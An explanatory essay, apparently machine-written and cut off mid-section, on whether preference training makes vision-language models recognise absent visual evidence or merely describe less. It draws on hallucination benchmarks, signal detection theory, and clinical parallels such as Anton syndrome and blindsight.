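# Does preference training teach vision-language models to know what they did not see?

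## What the question asks of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and medical scans, and describe surroundings for users who cannot see them. A characteristic error of these models is to describe objects that are not in the picture, or occasionally a whole picture when none was supplied. Developers try to reduce this error with preference training, in which they fine-tune a model on pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more likely than the worse one. The false descriptions do become rarer, but the reason is less clear. The model may simply describe less. It may already have had some internal sign that evidence was missing and begin to use it in its responses. Or it may gain the ability to distinguish what it has seen from what it has not.

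### From picture to words

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network that connects the two (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). The encoder divides the picture into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the patch's contents. The alignment network, which engineers usually call a projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors, called image tokens, join the tokens of the user's question in a single sequence, and the language model processes both kinds alike.

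The model then writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token based on everything already in the sequence. No step checks that there is an image or that the image is relevant to the question. Without the image tokens, the model still computes these probabilities, but from the question's wording.

The wording of a question often suggests much of the answer. "What color is the school bus?" implies that there is a bus and strongly suggests that it is yellow. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an older captioning system that wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture of a plate with no fork. A predictor that the researchers had trained on images alone suggested bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A second predictor, given only the preceding words, ranked "fork" first. Li and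 colleagues found the same tendency toward likely words in four early vision-language models. About half of the false objects in the models' descriptions belonged to the ten most common object types in COCO, the collection of annotated photographs that most of their visual training data was based on.

### Counting false claims

In this field, a hallucination is a claim about an image that the image does not support. A mirage is a failure in which the model answers as if it had seen the relevant image when it had not. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term for questions asked without an image, but it also covers the same failure when the model is given a blank image or a picture of something else. The fork is a hallucination, but if there had been no photograph, the plate, the broccoli and the fork together would have been a mirage.

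Three measures recur in the research, and all three concern hallucination. CHAIR, the oldest, comes from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program searches each caption for words that stand for any of 80 COCO object types, then compares them with the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned. It yields two rates:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

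In one of the paper's examples, a captioning system described a woman on the phone as being on a bench, but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was hallucinated, so the caption has a CHAIRi of 0.33 and a CHAIRs of 1.

Neither formula includes the objects that a caption leaves out. A caption with four true objects and one false one has a CHAIRi of 20%, and cutting it to two of the true objects lowers the rate to zero. CHAIRi also depends on the prompt. When Li and colleagues changed their request from a "short caption" to a "brief description", LLaVA's CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its captions became about 40% longer.

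For *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 images, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had annotators list every visible object, even the carpet and the floor. Alongside a version of CHAIR, AMBER reports Cover, which is object recall, the share of the listed objects that a caption names. It also reports Hal, the share of responses with any hallucination, and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of things a model is likely to hallucinate in such a scene. AMBER also includes yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and their contact with one another.

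POPE consists only of yes/no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues built it from 500 COCO images with six questions each, half about objects in the picture and half about objects not in it. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or, in the "adversarial" version, from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The first LLaVA answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions, whether or not the object was there, and so scored 51%.

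### What the DPO loss scores

Preference training starts from an image *v*, a prompt *q* and two responses, of which an annotator or another model has marked one, *y*⁺, as better than the other, *y*⁻. In work on hallucination the worse response usually contains more false objects. The commonest method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first fitted a separate model to predict the annotators' preferences and then trained the language model against it; DPO trains on the pairs directly. With the image added to the input, its loss is

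L = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), where r(y) = β · log( π(y | v, q) / π₀(y | v, q) )

Here π(y | v, q) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π₀ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the score r(y) measures how much more or less likely the response has become. The constant β scales the score, so with a smaller β the model must move further from the frozen copy to achieve the same margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The logistic function σ maps this margin to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns that value into a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows. Training therefore acts to widen the margin, most strongly for pairs in which the rejected response still has the higher score. Because only the margin matters, the preferred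 response may also become less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

In the broccoli example, the preferred caption stops at "broccoli" and the rejected one continues "and a fork". Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training cuts the probability of the fork caption to a thousandth of what it was and leaves the other caption's unchanged, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.1, a usual value. The loss is the same whether the model now uses the image tokens to check for a fork or has become less likely to write "fork" after "broccoli" for any image. This is because the formula depends only on the probabilities of the texts, which are the same in both cases.

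DPO conditions the probability of each response on the image as well as the text, so training can strengthen the model's use of the image. Suitable data would make this necessary. For example, if half the pairs showed plates with forks and preferred the caption that mentions one, a model that always avoided mentioning forks would have a higher loss on those pairs. Much therefore depends on whether the better response can be identified without the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates the rejected response by replacing some sentences in the model's own caption. The same model writes the replacements without the image, about objects that tend to appear with those in the caption. These sentences imitate real hallucinations well, but they may also have a recognizable style that a model could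 learn to avoid without using the image.

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the extreme case by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeating the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on a benchmark of open questions about pictures. The experiment is old and the model small, and ordinary DPO had barely improved its score (from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale with a maximum of six), so there was little gain for the images to account for. The result shows that preference training can proceed without drawing on the images, but not how often it does. To address this, *mDPO* adds a loss term that keeps the response fixed and varies the image, training the model to give the same text a higher probability with the intact picture than with a degraded copy.

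*Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that because the loss compares two responses under one fixed input, it does not favor a wider margin between them when the input becomes more informative. In the paper's test, removing a helpful caption hardly changed the margins, but the image stayed in place throughout, so the result applies to images only by analogy. *PEA-DPO* (Wu, Wang and He, 2026) examines images more directly. It analyzes internal representations and reports that models under multimodal preference training often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with its critical content removed.

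### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists met the same ambiguity in people who listen for faint tones. A listener who reports fewer false tones may hear better, or may have become slower to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two, and researchers now apply it to language models, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026). The theory supposes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, more on average when the signal is present, but with overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of present objects that receive a yes, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of absent objects that receive one. Then

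d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ ( z(H) + z(F) )

where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(93%) is about 1.48. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions of evidence. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them: positive for a cautious observer, negative for one who says yes easily. As a guide to size, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a d′ of 0 with 50% accuracy on a balanced test, a d′ of 1 with 69% and a d′ of 2 with 84%.

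Imagine a model that says yes to 93% of present objects and to 50% of absent ones, and two training procedures, A and B.

| | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93% | 50% | 71.5% | 1.48 | −0.74 |
| After training A | 70% | 17% | 76.5% | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| After training B | 93% | 17% | 88% | 2.43 | −0.26 |

Both procedures cut false claims from 50% to 17%, so that figure alone can't distinguish them. But A only moves the threshold for saying that an object is present. It leaves the model's ability to tell present objects from absent ones unchanged, and the model loses 23 points on present objects as a result. Accuracy doesn't show the difference either, because the old threshold was too lax and accuracy therefore rises by five points under A. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the converse observation about a model that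 assesses damaged buildings: where most cases are severe, a laxer criterion can raise recall, accuracy and F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

The same calculation works for published POPE results. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so H and F can be worked out from the accuracy and the overall share of yes answers. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) gives both figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and for RLAIF-V, a version of that model preference-trained on feedback from other AI models. On the adversarial questions, the original answers yes for 79.0% of present objects and 8.8% of absent ones. RLAIF-V answers yes for 66.3% and 2.9%. Sensitivity rises slightly, from 2.16 to 2.32, while the criterion rises from 0.27 to 0.74. On this test, the trained model looks much more like A than B.

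Sensitivity and bias are also separate in strong models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the best models had a higher d′ than young adults at telling AI-made portraits from photographs, but still leaned heavily toward one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI portraits as AI-made, and also 68.2% of the real ones.

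In theory, a change of bias moves c and leaves d′ unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models judging whether texts were AI-written, by telling them that 20% or 80% of the texts were. The criterion c moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, but d′ also shifted by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence on its own that one discriminates better. Both measures are also harder to interpret when hit rates are near 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that d′ and c then depend only on the false-alarm rate, so a model that has only become more cautious can appear to discriminate better. A test avoids this problem if it is hard enough that a more cautious model also gets fewer hits.

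### Knowing that one did not see

Even B has not shown that it knows when it failed to see. If a model is asked whether there is a fork in a clear photograph of a plate with no fork, "no" rests on evidence. If the image is blank, "no" is a guess, and the model should reply that the image does not settle the matter. POPE does not test this difference, because every POPE question comes with a photograph that settles it. The property at issue is answerability, meaning whether the image contains enough evidence to answer the question.

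Saying less does not show that a model knows what it did not see. A model that names two objects where it used to name five may have dropped three that it could not make out, or training may have shortened all its lists. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is missing. It is informative only when reported with false abstention, which means declining when the evidence is there. A model that declines every question produces no mirages, but its refusals do not depend on what it saw. Signal detection theory applies directly if we treat any answer as a "yes", an answer to an answerable question as a hit, and a mirage as a false alarm. The resulting d′ measures how closely the model's choice to answer or decline follows the evidence.

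Confidence ratings offer a finer test. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, distinguishes the type 1 task, a judgment about the world, from the type 2 task, a judgment about whether the first judgment was correct. An observer with high metacognitive sensitivity is more confident when right than when wrong. An observer can do well on the first task and poorly on the second. In blindsight, for example, a patient with damage to the visual cortex may locate an object fairly well without knowing it. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are a misleading measure of metacognitive sensitivity because they also rise when the type 1 task gets easier. Researchers therefore compute meta-d′, the d′ (type 1 sensitivity) that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the observer's real d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. In one of Fleming's simulations,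 adding noise to the confidence ratings but not the decisions of an observer with a d′ of 2 lowers this efficiency to about 64%.

All of this concerns a model's output. To look for information that the output doesn't reveal, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum, to predict a property from the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer). They might run the model on a thousand questions with the right image and a thousand with a blank one, record the activations at one layer, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. Accuracy well above chance means that a simple rule can distinguish the activations in the two conditions. It doesn't show whether the model uses that difference, because the rule is part of the probe.

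### Three explanations and their predictions

On the first view, preference training makes models say less, though not necessarily in fewer words. Lee examined four publicly released preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that their captions averaged between 75 and 93 words, against 90 for the original, while their object recall fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. The view predicts this fall in recall. It also predicts that a probe classifier can read as much about missing evidence after training as before. The model should be no more selective than before when it meets a kind of missing evidence that training never included, such as a photograph of the wrong patient's scan. If it declines more often, it should also do so on good images.

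The second view holds that models already have an internal sign that evidence is missing, and that training connects this sign to what they say. Post-training can change such connections, at least in text. *Represented but misread* found that in five of six model families, post-training moved models from giving a stated base rate too little weight to giving it too much. If this is what happens with images, a probe should detect missing evidence well in the untrained model and only slightly better, if at all, in the trained one. Object recall should not drop, because the sign is weak or absent when the object is in plain view. The new honesty should extend to unfamiliar cases, but only those in which a probe could already detect missing evidence before training.

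If training instead creates a new ability, the probe taken before training should perform near chance, or clearly worse than the one taken afterwards. Object recall should stay level or rise. On unfamiliar cases, this third view's predictions depend on what the model learned. A model that learned to recognize missing evidence in general should also decline to read a blurred chart or an X-ray of the wrong limb. If it learned only to recognize the black rectangles used in its training set, it will abstain perfectly on those but still confidently describe the wrong limb.

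Object recall can thus be evidence against the claim that models merely say less. But it cannot show whether training taught a model to report missing evidence it could already detect or gave it the ability to detect it, because recall stays intact in both cases. To tell these apart, researchers need probes of the same model from before and after training, on kinds of missing evidence that the training data did not contain. More than one explanation can also be true, since a single round of training may make a model say less about forks and respond more to a blank screen.

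## What confabulation, denied blindness and blindsight separate

Some blind people insist they can see, and some people who insist they see nothing can still point to a light. Neurologists study these patients because the injuries separate abilities that normally go together: taking in visual information, reporting it, and judging how reliable it is. The three explanations of preference training differ about these same abilities, so it helps to know how researchers have distinguished the abilities in people and where they still can't.

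### Patients who deny that they are blind

People with Anton syndrome are completely blind and unaware of it. The usual cause is a stroke that damages the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. Michel, Gao and colleagues, in *When visual metacognition fails* (2024), trace the first description to Seneca, who wrote about a woman named Harpaste. She had suddenly gone blind and kept asking her attendant to move her, saying her rooms were too dark.

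In a modern case, an examiner held a comb in front of a blind patient, who described it as a small exercise book. When the examiner suggested that the image might come from memory, the patient answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book." Other blind patients claim to see but describe nothing. One could not tell how many fingers his doctor was holding up, and when the doctor reminded him of his claim to see well, he raised his voice and said, "I can see well!!!" Both men denied their blindness, but only the first confabulated, meaning he gave a false account without intending to deceive anyone.

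Milder forms of this unawareness are common. After a stroke in one half of the visual cortex, people often lose sight in the opposite half of the visual field, a condition called hemianopia. Estimates of the share who don't notice range from 19% to 88%, partly because studies tested patients at different times after the stroke. These patients rarely confabulate, and most accept the loss once a clinician maps their visual field and shows them the result. In another study, 56% of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration did not know they had blind areas in their central vision, although some of these areas were as wide as a hand at arm's length.

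One patient who had lost all color vision called every object greyish and blamed the lighting. When someone asked whether colorless food was hard to eat, he said no, because you know what color your food is, and spinach "is just green". He still knew the colors of things and could answer from that knowledge, much as a language model can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a school bus it has not seen.

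Neurologists have proposed several explanations for Anton syndrome, but each fits only some patients. An early theory was that the injury disconnects vision from language, so patients keep talking without visual information. That might explain the false descriptions, but patients don't show in ways other than speech that they know they are blind. Another theory is that denial is a way of coping with the loss, but that doesn't easily explain why many hemianopic patients accept their deficit as soon as they see the test results.

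Mental imagery is a better candidate in cases like that of the comb. Imagery can survive damage to the early visual cortex, and a patient might mistake a vivid mental picture for sight. But imagery can't be the whole explanation, because people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who have lost vision and have elaborate visual hallucinations, know that they are visually impaired. The patient with the comb must also have failed at reality monitoring, the process that distinguishes signals generated within the brain from those caused by the outside world. Even this combination doesn't explain the man who described no fingers at all. Memory loss may contribute in some patients, who forget what normal sight was like or how badly they did on the last test. But most patients slowly learn that they are blind and do not forget it again.

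Michel and colleagues combine these explanations in one framework. To notice a visual deficit, they argue, a person has to form an expectation of what normal vision would deliver, compare it with what arrives, and revise their belief about their own sight when the two don't match. If any of these steps fails, the person goes on believing that their sight is normal. Imagery can replace the missing input, so that no mismatch arises. The lesion that destroys sight may also destroy the ability to generate visual expectations. Or the mismatch may arise but have no effect on belief, which might explain why the rare patients who deny blindness caused by damage earlier in the visual pathway than the cortex tend to have frontal lobe damage as well.

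On this account, a partial loss should be easier to notice than a total one, because a person needs some working visual machinery to form the expectation. Several patients realized they were blind only when their sight began to return. The evidence is mostly case reports, which the framework was partly designed to fit, and Michel and colleagues list the cause of confabulation among the open questions. They also describe hemianopic patients who compensate for their deficit by turning their heads and eyes toward the blind side, yet report no loss.

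### Confabulation without blindness

Confabulation is better known from memory disorders. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that follows thiamine deficiency, may calmly explain that he was at the office yesterday when he has been in a hospital for weeks. Such stories often contain real memories from another time. The patient seems to lack the check that would mark them as out of date.

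Armin Schnider and Radek Ptak tested this idea in 1999. They showed amnesic patients a long series of pictures and asked which ones had already appeared in that series. They then repeated the task with the same pictures, telling the patients to count only repetitions within the new run. Patients who confabulated spontaneously gave more false "yes" responses with each run, because they recognized pictures from earlier runs but could not tell whether their memory of them belonged to the present task. Other amnesic patients did not show this steep rise.

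Split-brain patients confabulate for another reason. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, usually to treat epilepsy, and in most people only the left half controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. They asked him to choose related pictures from a set, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not received the picture of the snow, but he gave the explanation as fact.

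Michel and colleagues distinguish two ways in which self-monitoring goes wrong. In an input failure, the monitoring process works but receives noisy or incomplete signals. In a computation failure, the process itself handles its signals badly. The split-brain patient seems to have had an input failure, since nothing reached the speaking half of his brain to show that an explanation was missing. Schnider and Ptak's patients look more like cases of computation failure. Both failures produce a fluent, sincere and false account, so we can't tell from the account alone which one caused it.

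### Blindsight

Patients with blindsight make the opposite error, saying that they see nothing and then responding correctly to what is there. The best-known early patient, DB, had damage to the right primary visual cortex (V1), where most visual information first reaches the cortex, and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed a light on that side and asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements corresponded only weakly to the light's position, but when he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

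Researchers have studied a patient called GY even more closely. Phillips writes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that a traffic accident at age eight destroyed almost all of V1 in GY's left hemisphere. "I've lost all the vision to my right," GY said, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Clinical tests confirm the blindness. Yet when researchers ask him which way something in his blind field is moving, he can be right nearly every time under some conditions.

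This kind of damage does not generally produce such abilities. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, twelve patients guessed whether a stimulus was present in the blind field and then judged emotions, gender and geometric shapes there. Every score was between 44% and 55%, which is chance. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two types among patients who do have the ability. Patients with type I report no awareness at all, while those with type II report a feeling that something is there but do not call it seeing.

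Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, describes blindsight as knowledge without metaknowledge, meaning that patients use information when forced to guess but do not know they have it. Whether this standard reading is correct depends on how researchers compare what patients can do with what they report, which is harder than it looks.

### Why yes/no answers and forced choices disagree

Most evidence for blindsight comes from comparing two kinds of task. In a yes/no task, the patient says whether a stimulus appeared. In a two-interval forced choice, a stimulus appears in one of two short periods and the patient must say which one. Campion, Latto and Smith, in *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?* (1983), objected that the patient may have weak vision and a very strict criterion for saying "yes", and that the forced choice may make this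 criterion irrelevant. Researchers still debate this objection.

Signal detection theory shows how large this effect can be. In a forced choice, the patient only has to pick the period with more evidence. The evidence from the two periods differs by d′ on average, and because each period has its own noise, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. So

share correct in forced choice = Φ( d′ / √2 )

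where Φ is the inverse of the z used earlier and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Take an imaginary patient with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion c of 2. This patient says yes to 11% of the stimuli that are present and to 0.3% of those that are absent, and so scores 55% on a balanced yes/no test, barely above chance. In a forced choice the same patient scores 86%. Nothing about the patient's vision has changed between the two tests.

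Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), tested whether this could account for GY. Phillips reports that GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes/no task and about 0 in forced choice, so a strict criterion clearly explains part of the gap. To find out whether it explains all of it, they had to compare sensitivity instead of accuracy. If we count "first" as a hit when the stimulus came first and as a false alarm when it came second, the formula above gives

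d′ (forced choice) = √2 · d′ (yes/no)

GY's results followed this rule for moving stimuli, and his blindsight looked like ordinary weak vision with a strict criterion. For static stimuli, however, his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes/no sensitivity could explain, even after the correction, although control subjects followed the rule with the same kind of stimuli.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques after surgeons had removed their left V1. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes/no task, the target appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to look at it if it appeared and keep its eyes still if it didn't. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session, with identical targets.

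| | Forced choice correct | Targets found in yes/no task | Expected from forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, affected side | 93.8% | 50.6% | 87.6% |
| Monkey A, affected side | 92.4% | 58.3% | 84.8% |
| Monkey T, normal side, faint target | 83.3% | 70.0% | 66.6% |
| Monkey A, normal side, faint target | 91.2% | 83.9% | 82.4% |

The last column is based on the assumption that a monkey with 93.8% correct located the target on 87.6% of trials and guessed right on half of the others. On the affected side, both monkeys missed far more targets than this predicts. When the targets were faint and on the healthy side, they missed no more than predicted, so weak vision alone doesn't explain the extra misses on the affected side.

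Yoshida and Isa then varied how often the target appeared, which moves the criterion, and calculated sensitivity across all the settings. It was still lower in the yes/no task, though above zero. A strict criterion doesn't explain the missed targets either, because both monkeys leaned toward "yes", one of them significantly. GY leaned toward "no". The researchers suggest this difference arises because a person in such a task is reporting an experience, while a monkey is trying to earn juice. GY's bias also disappeared when experimenters told him to guess whenever he was unsure.

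Why, then, would sensitivity itself be lower in the yes/no task? Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed that GY's criterion for static stimuli is unstable. If the threshold for saying yes varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of s, measured in units of the sensory noise, then

apparent d′ = true d′ / √(1 + s²)

When s is 1, a true d′ of 1.5 is measured as 1.06 in a yes/no task. Forced choice is unaffected because it uses no threshold. According to Phillips, each of GY's responses depended partly on the ones before it, which fits this account. The monkeys' results fit it too. Varying how often the target appears corrects for a constant bias, but not for a threshold that keeps moving.

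Alternatively, the √2 rule may be too unreliable to support the argument. Phillips cites work in which it failed for people with normal sight. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that some of those failures may come from assuming that evidence varies equally with and without a stimulus, which is often false in detection tasks. Azzopardi and Cowey avoided that assumption in an earlier study by measuring performance at several criteria. They found that the rule held for GY's good side but failed for static stimuli on his blind side.

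Ko and Lau, in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (2012), explain the unstable criterion, the strict criterion and GY's unreliable confidence with a single cause. Before the injury, a person learns how strong visual signals usually are and sets the criterion accordingly. The lesion makes all signals on one side much weaker. If the brain fails to update its record of usual signal strength, the old criterion is now far too strict, and attempts to adjust it without good information make it unstable. On this account, the basic failure is metacognitive, because the patient has visual signals but misjudges how much evidence they provide.

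### Unconscious perception or degraded vision

Phillips draws a different conclusion from much the same data. He argues that blindsight patients do see the stimuli consciously, but that the experience is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they decline to call it seeing. If he is right, blindsight is not evidence of perception without awareness.

The hardest result for this view comes from a 2011 study by Persaud and colleagues, which Michel and Lau describe. The researchers weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips answers that equal accuracy does not imply equal vision. A color-blind driver may use a traffic light's position to tell that it is red as accurately as anyone else, but still see it differently. If GY's experience on the blind side is odd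 enough, he might set a stricter criterion for reporting awareness there without being less conscious of the stimulus.

GY also bet on his answers. He bet high as often on the blind side as on the good side, so he knew he was doing well overall. But his high bets on the blind side were a poorer guide to which answers were right. Phillips suggests that aversion to losing money or a poor betting strategy could explain this. Michel and Lau think this unlikely, because either one should have changed how often GY bet high, and that was the same on both sides. They add that if his blind side gave him experiences that were merely unfamiliar, he should have learned to use them after years of living with his condition and taking part in many such experiments.

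In another experiment, researchers asked GY to choose the place where a pattern had not appeared. At high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's actual position 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was supposed to choose it (64%). The researchers concluded that he could not have been conscious of this information because he could not use it flexibly. Phillips has a simpler explanation. GY may have followed his usual rule of picking the stronger side and switched only when he was sure he had seen something, which would rarely happen because his criterion was so strict.

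The wording of the question also matters. Michel and Lau note that in one study GY's blind field nearly vanished when he reported whether he was "aware" of a stimulus instead of whether he had "seen" it. Phillips takes such results as signs of weak conscious vision. Michel and Lau reply that a patient can learn to notice that something happened, perhaps from his own eye movements, without experiencing the feature he correctly identifies. Derrien and colleagues think both sides are partly right, and that patients range from no awareness through a vague feeling to something like sight, depending on the lesion and the task.

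This dispute rests on a disagreement about what a criterion is. Researchers often treat it as a choice about how to respond, which has no effect on perception. Michel and Lau argue that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which a person has no experience, whatever they decide to report. The two kinds of criterion can produce identical answers, so signal detection theory can't settle the dispute by itself, even with perfect data.

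Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, goes further and questions whether confidence and criteria measure experience at all. A person with their eyes shut may be confident about what is in front of them but have no visual experience of it. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may lose confidence in every perceptual judgment while still seeing as well as before. Abid objects that Ko and Lau assume the link between such measures and what patients experience.

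The objection weakens claims about what blindsight is like, but not the behavioral findings. GY reports far less than he can discriminate, and his confidence separates his right answers from his wrong ones less well than it should. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) found the opposite pattern in *Blind Insight*. They asked 450 people whether sequences followed a set of hidden rules, and those who did no better than chance were still more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. These findings concern answers, choices and ratings, which researchers can also collect from a language model without taking a position on whether it has experiences.

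### A lesion in an artificial network

No one can remove and restore a patient's visual cortex, so Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues tried something similar in small image classifiers in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023). Each network had one output that classified a picture, for instance as one of two handwritten digits, and another that estimated the probability that the classification was correct. The researchers trained both outputs together on pictures with varying contrast and noise. In the intact networks, meta-d′ was about equal to d′, which means that the confidence estimates reflected all the information behind the decision.

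They then imitated a V1 lesion by multiplying all activations in the first layer by 0.01. The small remainder stood for the signals that reach the rest of a patient's brain by routes that bypass V1. Across 100 trained networks, d′ stayed high and meta-d′ fell to about zero. The networks still told the pictures apart, but their confidence was low and no longer differed between right and wrong answers. The researchers set new cutoffs for the damaged networks from those networks' own ratings, so the fall in meta-d′ was not simply due to every rating dropping below a fixed cutoff.

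A likely reason is that the scaling shrinks signal and noise together. This can preserve the balance of evidence between two digits, but the confidence output learned to interpret inputs at normal strength and was never trained on inputs this weak. If so, the result resembles Ko and Lau's explanation of blindsight, in which the signals change but the system still interprets them as it did before.

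Webb and colleagues found that decisions and confidence in the damaged networks both depended on essentially the same internal variable, and that damage to the layer just before the outputs did not selectively impair confidence. The networks had no separate monitoring part that had broken, so a large gap between performance and confidence does not prove that a system has two separate mechanisms. Scaling down the first layer made the network too doubtful, whereas adding random noise to that layer made it too sure, with d′ falling as confidence rose.

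The simulation only roughly matches the patients. Some data suggest that meta-d′ in blindsight is low but above zero, a pattern the networks can also produce. Webb and colleagues also trained their networks explicitly to estimate their own accuracy, which a vision-language model that has only learned to continue text has not been trained to do.

### From patients to models

Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in what a vision-language model might do.

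| Clinical pattern | What comes apart | Corresponding model behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Anton syndrome with confabulation | The patient has no sight but describes objects as seen | A mirage: the model describes an image that is missing or blank |
| Anton syndrome without confabulation | The patient claims to see but can describe nothing | The model confirms that it can see the image but gives no details |
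| Charles Bonnet syndrome | The patient has visual hallucinations and knows that their sight is impaired | The model guesses what the image would show and states that it has no image |
| Confabulation in amnesia | A real memory appears in the wrong context | A hallucination: the model adds a fork because forks often accompany plates |
| Split-brain explanation | The patient explains a choice without access to its cause | The model justifies an answer with visual details that did not affect it |
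| Blindsight | The patient discriminates well and reports seeing nothing | The model can distinguish a real image from a blank one when forced to choose, but its ordinary answers ignore the difference |
| GY's bets | The patient knows how often he is right, but less well when | The model's average confidence matches its accuracy but barely separates right answers from wrong ones |

The blindsight row is close to the second explanation of preference training, in which a model already has a signal that evidence is missing and learns to report it. But the model would make the opposite error from GY. GY has evidence that something is there but denies seeing it, because his criterion for saying "I see it" is too strict. The model would have evidence that nothing is there but describe something anyway, because its criterion would be too lax. Training that made the model more cautious would make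 its criterion stricter without improving its discrimination, which is what the first explanation predicts.

A probe is also a weaker test than a forced choice. DB's pointing showed that information about the light affected his behavior, whereas a probe may detect a difference that affects nothing the model writes. A closer equivalent of DB's test is to make the model choose between "there is an image" and "there is no image", and to compare that choice with its free answers.

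The comparison with lesions is also misleading because nothing in the model is damaged when a user sends a black rectangle. The language model receives an accurate representation of a black image, so its situation is closer to that of a healthy person in a dark room than to Harpaste's. Patients with Anton syndrome may fail to notice their blindness because the lesion also destroyed the parts of the brain they would need to notice it, but that explanation doesn't apply to a model whose parts all work.

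The deepest difference between these cases and a vision-language model is that each of them began with an ability that could be lost. GY had eight years of normal sight before his accident. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys scored above 95% on both tasks before surgery, and Webb and colleagues' networks had accurate confidence until their first layer was scaled down. Researchers had measured the earlier ability in both the monkeys and the networks. Patients with Anton syndrome who recover their insight can draw on a lifetime of knowing what it is like to see. A vision-language model may never have learned to judge whether it has seen something. If so, preference training would have to build that ability from its training examples rather than restore it.

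## The view that preference training makes models say less

If a model has only the examples in preference training to teach it to recognize what it saw, it may learn something simpler, such as naming fewer objects. That gives it fewer chances to name a false one and requires no new ability. Several results from 2026 suggest that this simpler change explains much of the improvement in captions and nearly all of the change in yes/no answers.

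### Why training can reward silence

Preference training compares whole responses, so a single comparison doesn't indicate which sentence was at fault. When a long caption loses to another because it mentions one object that isn't in the image, DPO tends to make all the text found only in the losing caption less likely, including true sentences.

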